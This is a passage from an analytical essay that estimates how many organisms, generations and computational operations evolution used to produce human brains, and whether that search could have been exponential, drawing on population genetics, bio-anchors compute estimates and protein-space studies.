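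The effective size also changed over time. *Mutation Rate Variation is a Primary Determinant of the Distribution* cites estimates from 7,300 to 12,500 for the period before people left Africa, while *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* finds values up to about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) infers that the ancestral population split in two about 1.5 million years ago, the larger branch shrank sharply soon afterwards, and the two merged again about 300,000 years ago. Yoo and colleagues estimate an effective size of 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. If the human line had stayed that large for the first tenth of its separate history, the count of 3 × 10⁹ would nearly triple.

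### Generations in series, individuals in parallel

In computing terms, generations run in series and the members of a population run in parallel. A larger population tries more mutations at once but doesn't make generations pass any faster, so organisms and generations are not interchangeable.

The number of generations limits how many changes can build on one another. In an idealised population of 10,000, a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring takes about 2,000 generations to spread to everyone, if it survives at all. About 150 such mutations could therefore spread one after another in 3 × 10⁵ generations. In a population of a million, each would take longer, about 2,900 generations. Many mutations can spread at the same time, because sex brings together mutations that arose in different individuals. The limit of 150 therefore applies only to chains in which no mutation is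 useful until the previous one has spread to everyone.

Earlier ancestors had many more generations. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* allows 1.1 million generations between the human lineage's split from macaques and its split from chimpanzees. Before that, many ancestors were small animals that probably bred young. If they averaged one generation a year, the line from the first nervous systems to humans contains about 5 × 10⁸ generations. Almost all of the roughly 10³⁰ animal trials therefore ran in parallel, so evolution could not have used them for a search that required 10³⁰ steps in sequence.

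Population size limits how many mutations evolution can try in each generation. *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of parents and children in a family of 28 people. It found between 98 and 206 new mutations per child, of which about 75 were changes to a single letter of DNA. At this rate, any particular single-letter change arises about once in 130 million births. That is about once every 1,300 generations in a population with 100,000 births per generation, and about once every 13 generations in a population with ten million.

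Over 3 × 10¹⁰ births, each possible single-letter change would have arisen more than 200 times on average. Nearly every such change to the genome therefore occurred in human ancestors, most of them repeatedly. But the chance that two particular changes ever arose together in the same newborn is about two in a million. The two could still have combined over time if the first was useful, or was harmless and lasted until the second arose in one of its carriers.

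The number of new mutations per birth also differs between species. A newborn epaulette shark has only about five new single-letter mutations, according to *Low mutation rate in epaulette sharks*, so evolution tries far fewer new changes per shark birth than per human birth.

Effective size also limits which advantages selection can act on. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains that effective size and the strength of selection together determine how well selection spreads good variants and removes bad ones. With an effective size of 10⁴, drift largely outweighs selection on any advantage smaller than about one part in 20,000.

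### Why a birth is a noisy and repetitive test

An animal with a slightly better brain may die in a drought before it breeds, and one with a worse brain may leave many young by luck. If animals have two offspring on average and the number varies only by chance, someone comparing two gene variants would have to follow about 40,000 carriers of each to see a 1% difference in their average number of offspring clearly.

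Most useful mutations therefore disappear soon after they arise. In an idealised population, a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading to everyone. If the effective size is a tenth of the actual size only because luck gives some individuals many more offspring than others, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Such a population produces ten times as many mutations as an idealised one of the same effective size, but each is a tenth as likely to spread. The effective figure of 3 × 10⁹ trials is therefore more useful than the actual number of births for counting how many new mutations of this kind spread. On that figure, any particular single-letter mutation with a 1% advantage has roughly an even chance of having arisen and spread since the split from chimpanzees.

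Mergeay argues against relying on effective population size alone, because selection acts on actual individuals. A larger population contains a wider range of genotypes, and if ten animals share a good one, a single accident will not eliminate it. This helps variants that are already common, but a new mutation starts in one individual.

Changing conditions add more noise. A variant that does best in one season may do worst in the next, and *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* finds that such reversals can greatly strengthen drift.

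The number of distinct designs that evolution tried is also much smaller than the number of trials, because each new organism mostly repeats earlier ones. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* reports that a typical human genome differs from the standard reference genome at 4.1 to 5.0 million of about three billion positions, and that most of these differences are common in the population. A newborn is thus mainly a new mixture of old variants, plus a hundred or so new mutations, most of which have little or no effect. Bacteria repeat themselves even more, since typically only about one division in several hundred introduces any mutation.

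Some of this repetition is useful because a single birth is weak evidence of whether a variant is good. Selection needs many carriers before the variant's average effect outweighs luck. But trials used to measure old variants more accurately are not available for trying new ones.

The counts below use the turnover and population sizes assumed above. They don't include the operations that neurons performed during each animal's life.

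| What is counted | Rough number | Main uncertainty | What it is relevant to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cells | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ | Past productivity and lifespans of cells | The cell machinery that brains inherited |
| Animals with nervous systems | 10²⁹ to 10³¹ | Lifespans of nematodes and past numbers of animals | The chance that some lineage would evolve a mind |
| Vertebrates | 10²³ to 10²⁴, or about 10²⁸ with eggs | Number of fish, and whether eggs count | The evolution of vertebrate brains |
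| Births in the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | Actual population size and deaths in childhood | The supply of new mutations |
| The same lineage, counted by effective size | 3 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | Size of the early population | How many useful mutations spread |
| Generations since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10⁵ to 5 × 10⁵ | Date of the split and age of parents | Changes that had to happen in sequence |
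| Generations since the first nervous systems | About 5 × 10⁸ | Age at which early ancestors bred | The longest possible sequence of changes to the brain |

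## How many neural and physical operations evolution used

Every trial also took some computation, because an animal's neurons work throughout its life. Several researchers have estimated the total, mostly to find out how much computing power it would take to produce a human-level mind by repeating evolution on computers. They therefore express it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The estimates range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, largely because the researchers counted different things.

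### Neurons in all animals

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) started with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and assumed each had 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for birds, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming fewer than 10⁷ people were alive at once, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

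The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of a neuron's activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units may take 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple model.

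Shulman and Bostrom then supposed that a computer had to simulate a billion years of this activity in one year, and concluded that it would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The lower end looks too low. Even the least demanding of these models takes about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, so simulating 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than in life would take 10³⁴ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 30 million seconds in a year, the totals are then about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP with the least demanding models, 3 × 10⁴⁴ with simple ones and 4 × 10⁵¹ with the most detailed. Nearly all of this uncertainty is about how much of a neuron's detail matters to what the brain does.

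Cotra (2020) estimated that animals' nervous systems have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over evolutionary history, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that 10²¹ small animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, close to the roughly 7,500 synapses in the nematode *C. elegans*. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by the roughly 600 million years that animals with neurons have existed, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

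Large brains would not change this much. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, seven billion people perform 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the nematodes do, and for most of the past there were no people. The figure for the brain comes from a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match human performance. Other estimates range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹.

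Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons. She bases her count on a nematode like *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, so her estimate includes roughly a thirtieth as many neurons as theirs. It also assumes about a thirtieth of the computation per neuron and a third of the time. She says she did not investigate her figures very thoroughly. She also mentions that they leave out the cells from which neurons evolved, and that simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

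Cotra describes these animals as human ancestors, but the human lineage alone used far fewer operations. If 10⁵ adults were alive at any given time in the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### The cost of the world around the neurons

A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that anyone simulating evolution would therefore have to simulate the environment as well. Similarly, a computer running AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, must also keep track of the board. Sempere doesn't settle on how much computation simulating the environment would take. At the low end he considers the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and at the high end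 a whole Earth in as much detail as current atmospheric simulations.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of the criticisms, calculate totals from these examples. Running the Minecraft hardware for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulated the global atmosphere would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both totals are negligible compared with 10⁴¹, but neither simulation would provide an environment for 10²¹ animals. A computer running Minecraft generates surroundings for one player, and a global atmospheric model divides the air into blocks kilometres across and contains no food for animals.

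A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* estimated how much computation a better environment would need. Giving the environment 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second would add less than half to Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 10¹² FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly what a high-end graphics card performs. That might be enough for detailed physics, though Sempere replied that objects moving between squares would complicate the simulation. Divided among the worms, however, it is only a few thousand FLOP per second each. If every worm needed its own graphics card, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

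The commenter doubts that the worms matter that much. The discussion also quotes Cotra's answer that programs that play video games currently take about as much computation as the games themselves, so the environment probably would not account for most of the computation. That is weak evidence about evolution, because programmers design video games to run with little computation. It is still unclear how simple a world could be and produce intelligence.

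*Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* proposes a simulation of every molecule. It argues that evolution changes DNA and that neurons have no "privileged position" in that process, since an animal's heart, gut and environment also affect whether it reproduces. The post assumes one operation per second for each atom, 10²⁸ atoms in a person and 10¹⁰ people, then multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment. That gives 10⁴⁴ atoms and, over 10¹⁶ seconds, 10⁶⁰ operations. The post gives the total as 10⁷⁰, an error that Ahuja and Schmidt correct.

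The point about neurons is sound, but little supports the number. The factor of a million is a guess, and one operation per second is far too few to simulate an atom. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10⁷⁵. Most of those operations would simulate matter whose exact motions didn't affect which animals survived.

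### What the Earth's energy allows

Another approach avoids counting animals or atoms and asks how much computation the energy reaching the Earth could have powered. It relies on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. A memory that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the memory into one fixed state, whichever state it was in before, and so lowers its entropy, a measure of how many states are possible. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum energy is

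E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, as *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) explains. At 300 kelvin, a warm day on Earth, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit doesn't apply to operations that lose no information, so a computer that could reverse each of its steps might in principle use less.

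Ege Erdil applies the limit to the whole Earth in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, his calculation starts from an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, that would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year. Erdil then makes these reductions:

| Reason | Divide by |
| --- | --- |
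| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 100 |
| One FLOP takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems use more energy than the minimum | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

This leaves between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year, or 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ over the past billion years. Erdil settles on 10⁴⁵, which he considers a safe upper bound.

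Ahuja and Schmidt think the bound can be lower. They replace the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human being, reasoning that humans get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the body gets 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Their upper bounds are 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the whole body's efficiency and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the brain's alone, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a billion years of the Earth's energy, at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, would give 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ must therefore include further reductions, by a factor of about two million, and is only as reliable as those reductions.

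The energy in food gives a better check on Cotra's total. According to *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025), photosynthesis captures between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ watts. If animals obtain a tenth of the lower figure and their nervous systems use a twentieth of that, neurons have 5 × 10¹¹ watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then neurons with the same efficiency would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second in total, close to Cotra's 10²⁵. The tenth and the twentieth are guesses, but even if neurons used all the energy that photosynthesis captures, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds would be at most 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about right for a human brain, 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable estimate for all nervous systems over that time. If the brain needs a million times more, the total rises by the same factor.

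### Operations inside cells

Most of the chemistry in an animal happens outside its brain, and most organisms have no brain. Lloyd and Reilly count the making or breaking of any chemical bond in a living thing as one operation. Dividing the energy that photosynthesis captures each second by the energy of a bond gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations per second for all life. Over four billion years, that adds up to 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² operations.

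The cells of one human body perform an estimated 10²⁰ to 10²² such operations per second. The brain contributes about 10¹⁹ if an operation is the release or binding of one molecule of neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. The brain's figure falls to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ if an operation is the firing of a neuron or synapse, and to a few times 10¹² if only the information in the neurons' pulses counts. The estimate for the brain therefore varies by a factor of more than a million depending on the definition.

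Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, count transcription, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. They estimate that all organisms together contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ bases, the letters of DNA. If cells were transcribing all of it at 30 bases per second, they would perform about 1.6 × 10³⁹ operations per second. Landenmark and colleagues call this a potential speed and say the real one is much lower. It must be lower because each base added to a strand of RNA requires a new bond, and their figure is more than 10,000 times the number of bonds that all life makes and breaks per second, according to Lloyd and Reilly.

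In 2025, Philip Kurian published lower and upper bounds on the number of operations in *Science Advances* that lie about twenty orders of magnitude apart. As Lloyd and Reilly describe them, the lower bound, about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴², counts only photons that molecules in a cell's protein fibres emit collectively. The upper bound, near 10⁶⁰, assumes that organisms' entire mass is converted into energy by E = mc² and used for computation. It follows from a theorem in quantum physics that a system's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its energy. *Computational capacity of the universe* uses the same theorem to show that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations.

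Landauer's limit is much more restrictive for life. Photosynthesis at 10¹⁵ watts for four billion years would provide enough energy to erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits, so nearly all of Kurian's 10⁶⁰ operations would have to be reversible. Some processes in cells come close to this limit. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) finds that translation, in which cells build proteins from genetic instructions, uses only about ten times the minimum energy.

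| Estimate | What counts as an operation | Total | What drives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shulman and Bostrom | FLOP to simulate neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ | Detail of the neuron model |
| Cotra | FLOP to match nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | Number of small animals and FLOP for each |
| Erdil | FLOP, from the Earth's energy | 10⁴⁵ | Distance from Landauer's limit and share of energy that counts |
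| Lloyd and Reilly | Making or breaking a chemical bond | 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² | Treating all of life's chemistry as computation |
| *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* | One update per atom per second | 10⁶⁰ | Number of atoms and detail of the simulation |

### Testing a candidate and the number of candidates

Cotra's total depends on how many animals are alive at a time, not on how long each one lives. If nematodes lived half as long and their numbers stayed the same, evolution would have had twice as many trials with the same number of neural operations. So the 10⁴¹ figure doesn't measure how many designs evolution tried. Most of those operations went into keeping animals moving, feeding and mating.

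If evolution tested N organisms and each used an average of c operations, it used N × c operations in total. Dividing 10⁴¹ FLOP among about 10³⁰ animals gives 10¹¹ FLOP per life. By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, ten trillion times as much as the average animal in this calculation, but a human life still counts as only one trial.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* makes it easy to separate the two factors, because it lists the generations and individuals in several imagined re-runs of evolution:

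| Generations | Individuals in each | Total individuals | FLOP for the whole run | FLOP per individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10⁷ | 10³¹ to 10³⁵ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10¹¹ | 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ |

Each life takes the same amount of computation in every row, so the runs differ only in how many candidates they test. The largest run tests only 10¹⁵ candidates, although it may use more computation than all the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate.

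The argument about intractability depends on the number of candidates. In the example of the warning signs, checking whether ten signs reveal every danger is quick, and the search is hard because there are 75 billion ways to choose them. If the computation needed to test a brain grows only polynomially with the brain's size, the search can grow exponentially only if the number of candidates does. Treating Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations as 10⁴¹ candidates therefore makes evolution's search look about 10¹¹ times larger than it was. For the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees, the same mistake turns about 3 × 10¹⁰ adults into 2 × 10³⁴ candidates.

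Neurons also search. An animal that learns where to find food tries many actions during its life and keeps those that work. But its genes don't record what it learned, and the knowledge disappears when it dies unless other animals copy it. Learning can still help evolution. Rich and colleagues' theorems suggest that evolution need not do in advance the work an animal does for itself, so the operations of a learning brain may have made the target easier to find without adding any candidates to the search.

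Ahuja and Schmidt report a proposal by Jennifer Lin to estimate how many brain designs evolution could have explored, then work out how much computation various methods would need to find a human brain among them. This would come closer to measuring the search itself. Lin gives no number. She thinks nobody yet knows how to specify the full range of possible designs, because brains have complicated networks that change during life.

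### What evolution used and what a re-run would need

To say that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP means that a computer would need about that many to imitate the nervous systems involved, given some assumption about which details matter. Real neurons don't perform floating-point operations. Evolution also had the environment "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, so simulating the environment adds to the computation a re-run would need but not to the number of neural operations evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget sets no upper limit on what a faithful re-run would need. Their review also mentions an increase of up to a factor of a million in case evolution on Earth was lucky, but this too applies to what a reliable re-run would need, not to how many operations took place.

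A re-run could also take much less computation than evolution itself did. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that are always lethal. In very dangerous places, animals may die before the ability to learn helps them. An engineer could avoid much of this and replace a whole lifetime with a short test. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck made survival a poor measure of ability.

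Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation all this would save, and mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. Dividing Cotra's total by 10²⁵ would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which by her figures is about ten seconds of activity in one human brain. That can't be enough to evolve anything like a human, so savings of that size make sense only if the original total was far higher than 10⁴¹ FLOP. The smaller savings would still leave a very large computation. Ho and Erdil, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that AI training beyond about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably need radically different hardware. A full re-run of evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP would take a million times as much computation.

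Many of these savings come from changing the search. An engineer who rewards intelligence directly and gradually makes the tests harder gives the candidates a different fitness landscape from the one animals faced. If such a re-run needed little computation, it would show that some search for a mind is feasible, but evolution's own search could still have been much harder.

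## What the budget buys against an exponential cost

A blind search through every string of n bits has 2ⁿ candidates to try, so the longest string length that evolution could have searched completely, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of its budget. Counting each neural operation as a new candidate gives the most generous limit, although operations are not actually candidates. On that assumption, Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would cover every string of 136 bits. A DNA letter carries 2 bits because there are four letters, and an amino acid carries about 4.3 because proteins are made from twenty kinds. So 136 bits come to 68 DNA letters or 31 amino acids.

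| Budget | What it counts | Bits | DNA letters | Amino acids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | Births in the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 35 | 17 | 8 |
| 10³¹ | All animals with nervous systems, at the high end | 103 | 51 | 23 |
| 10⁴¹ | Cotra's estimate for all nervous systems | 136 | 68 | 31 |
| 10⁴⁵ | Erdil's bound from the Earth's energy | 149 | 74 | 34 |
| 10¹²⁰ | The most operations the universe can have performed | 399 | 199 | 92 |

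The last row uses the limit from *Computational capacity of the universe*. Davies (2004) makes the same conversion in *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* and gives 1,000 letters as the typical length of a gene. So a computer the size of the universe, running since the Big Bang, could not have tried every possible sequence for a gene of that length, let alone for the human genome, which has about three billion letters.

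An error of ten orders of magnitude in the budget moves the limit for a blind search by only 33 bits, or about 16 letters. The whole range of estimates, from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ operations, moves it by 66 bits, so it hardly matters whether one estimates the budget by counting nematodes or atoms.

### Slower exponentials

The computation an exponential search needs doesn't always double with each extra bit. If it grows as 1.1ⁿ, it doubles only when n rises by about seven. Theorists often call 2^√n exponential too, as Aaronson notes, though it grows more slowly still. The table gives the largest n that each budget allows.

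| Cost of the search | 10³¹ steps | 10⁴¹ steps | 10⁴⁵ steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2ⁿ | 103 | 136 | 149 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 750 | 990 | 1,090 |
| 2^√n | 10,600 | 18,500 | 22,300 |
| n³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |

Changing the cost function moves the limit much further than changing the budget does.

Such costs occur in practice, for example in Concorde, a program that finds the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions*, found that some widely studied kinds of instance are much easier than earlier work had suggested. *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) reports that Concorde's median running time grows roughly as 1.24^√n for cities placed at random. *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) reports growth of about 1.07ⁿ and 1.30ⁿ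 on two families of deliberately difficult layouts. Ignoring constant factors, 10⁴¹ steps would be enough for about 190,000 cities at the first rate, 1,350 at the second and 356 at the third.

The budget therefore rules out trying every genome, but it doesn't rule out every exponential search.

### How many candidates work

If a fraction f of the candidates work, a blind search needs about 1/f random trials to find one, however many candidates there are. With 10⁴¹ trials, it would probably find one if more than one in 10⁴¹ candidates works.

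Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, measured such a fraction. They made 6 × 10¹² random proteins, each 80 amino acids long and attached to the RNA that encoded it. They then selected the proteins that stuck to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and copied and retested the survivors over several rounds. About 10¹⁰⁴ proteins of that length are possible, so the sample was a tiny fraction of them. It still yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Szostak later told ASBMB Today that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins was of this kind. A blind search therefore takes about 2³⁷ trials to find one, although specifying a particular protein of that length takes 346 bits.

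That fraction may be too high. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. After further mutation and selection, though, Keefe and Szostak obtained proteins that bound ATP without the RNA.

Less demanding functions are more common. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* puts the chance that a random short chain of amino acids binds a given target at about one in a million. *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival* describes a gene, found among about 10⁸ random sequences, that helps the bacterium *E. coli* survive. Some ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, occur about once in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, according to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026). But *A methodology for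 calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* reports that no random library has produced an enzyme whose parts must sit in a precise arrangement. A library the size of Keefe and Szostak's would probably miss anything much rarer than one in 10¹³, so such enzymes could be too rare to turn up in one and still common enough for life to find.

Life has tried far more proteins than any laboratory. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, calculate an upper limit of 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. This assumes that 10³⁰ bacteria each have 10⁴ genes, no two alike, and that every gene changes into a completely new one each year for four billion years. Their lower limit is 4 × 10²¹, from 10⁹ species with a thousand sequences each, but they also say that only one sequence per species changes each year, which would give 4 × 10¹⁸.

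All these numbers are tiny beside the 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids. But Dryden and colleagues argue that the exact amino acid is irrelevant at most positions. If it matters only whether each amino acid attracts or repels water, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and each covers some 10¹⁰⁰ interchangeable proteins. If only the 33 or so positions on the surface matter, there are about 10¹⁰ patterns. They conclude that life may have tried every kind of protein that matters, and that a second run of evolution would produce similar ones.

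Some of Dryden and colleagues' comparisons are too generous. At the upper limit, they count every chain of 100 amino acids built from three kinds as explored, but there are 5 × 10⁴⁷ such chains, about ten thousand times the limit. The limit itself is extreme, since bacteria mostly copy their genes unchanged. *Percolation in protein sequence space* uses the same figure of 10⁴³ sequences and stresses how small it is compared with the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible for a medium-sized protein. It infers that the working sequences must form a connected network, because selection could not have found them if they were isolated from one another. Dryden and colleagues could accept this arithmetic, because their case depends on how many of the 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences are equivalent, which nobody has measured for most functions.

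Even a complete search of protein space would supply only the parts of a brain, which needs thousands of different proteins in the right cells at the right times. If a blind search had to find several at once, their probabilities would multiply. Finding seven proteins as common as one in a million would need 140 bits, more than 10⁴¹ trials can supply, and finding four as rare as the ATP binders would also exceed that limit. Selection avoids this by keeping each useful protein as it appears, so the numbers of trials needed for each protein add instead of multiplying. Nobody knows what fraction of genomes would grow a brain, but these figures make it very unlikely that the fraction is anywhere near one in 10⁴¹.

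### Baum's estimate of the search

Eric Baum did a calculation of this kind for the mind as a whole. In *What is Thought?* (2004), he argues that the mind is a compact program, encoded mostly in DNA, that evolution produced. A program much shorter than the experience that shaped it has to capture regularities in the world, because it has no room to store the experience itself. Those regularities still hold in situations that no ancestor met.

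Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's very rough estimate that evolution ran through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. That might be enough for an exponential search over strings of about 100 bits, but Baum puts the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits. He then imagines a method that finds the best n-bit program after trying only n⁴ candidates. For 80 million bits, it would try about 4 × 10³¹ candidates, few enough for evolution to have tried.

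Baum's explanation therefore depends on both a vast number of trials and a search far better than a blind one. He credits evolution with "truly massive computational resources" and points out that it ran for billions of years before it found Hox genes, which control where parts of the body grow. But he also thinks evolution learned to search better over time. With such genes in place, a single mutation can produce a recognisable variant, such as a fly with an extra pair of wings, whereas a random edit would break most computer programs.

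The n⁴ method is hypothetical. Palermo suggests that a method like it becomes plausible if evolution only had to find a good program, not the best, because it could then improve a working one step by step. That is a reason to expect a cost below 2ⁿ, but it doesn't give the exponent, and at n = 80 million each extra power of n multiplies the cost by 80 million. A cost of n⁵ would be 3 × 10³⁹ trials, more than the total number of Baum's creatures.

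### Whether evolution could afford an exponential search

Baum's figure of 80 million bits can also test the idea that the search was intractable in general but feasible once. If a search over n bits takes cⁿ steps, c can be at most about 1.0000012 for the search to stay within 10⁴¹ steps at n = 80 million. The slowest exponential growth among the Concorde results, 1.07ⁿ, would exceed 10⁴¹ steps before n reached 1,400. Even 2^√n comes to about 10²⁷⁰⁰ steps at n = 80 million.

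Someone who prefers this reading can reply that n should count only the choices that are hard to get right together, rather than the length of the program. Much of the DNA might allow many alternatives, as proteins do, and the design of a brain might depend on only a few hundred such choices. If the computation needed grows as 1.1ⁿ, evolution had enough for 990 of them. This reply could be right, but nobody has identified those choices or shown that there are so few.

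The reading also implies that evolution stopped close to the largest size it could have searched. Whatever the value of c, an exponential search that takes 10⁴¹ steps at one size takes nearly 13,000 times as many at a size 10% larger. If the number of steps grew as n⁵, the larger size would take only 1.6 times as many.

By the same arithmetic, most of the trials in an exponential search come near the end. Suppose that reaching the human brain took 10³¹ trials, about the largest estimate for all animals, and that the human brain is 1% more complex than the brain of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. About half of the trials should then have come after the split. But the human lineage has had only about 3 × 10¹⁰ births since then, or one for every 3 × 10²⁰ trials. The record therefore fits badly with a search in which the number of trials needed grew exponentially all the way from the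 first nervous systems to humans. The reading fits better if most of the trials were needed early, perhaps to evolve neurons or the genes that lay out a brain, and later growth needed few. But then it no longer implies that minds slightly more complex than ours were out of reach.

### Why one success does not show how the cost grows

If evolution took 10³⁰ trials to solve a problem of size n = 1,000, that would fit both a search that takes n¹⁰ trials and one that takes 1.0715ⁿ trials.

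| n | n¹⁰ | 1.0715ⁿ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 2,000 | 10³³ | 10⁶⁰ |

At twice the size, the two predictions differ by a factor of 10²⁷. Yet the success at size 1,000 is equally good evidence for the first search, which is tractable, and the second, which is intractable.

A large success can also come from an easy instance. A presentation hosted by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences reports that programs have found the best tour for a real-world travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. Smaller problems can be much harder. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) describes a layout of 1,000 cities that the solver Concorde would need more than 4 × 10²¹ years to solve, judging by its times on smaller layouts of the same kind. Concorde solved every standard test problem of up to 1,000 cities within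 129 seconds.

To find out how a cost grows, researchers have to solve problems of many sizes. Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, timed several programs on hard random logical formulas of different sizes, fitted polynomial and exponential curves to the times, and checked which curve predicted the times for further sizes. Running times grew polynomially for programs that start with a random guess and keep adjusting it, but exponentially for programs that work through the possibilities systematically, on the same kind of formula. So an exponential cost for one way of finding brains would not show that the cost for selection is also exponential.

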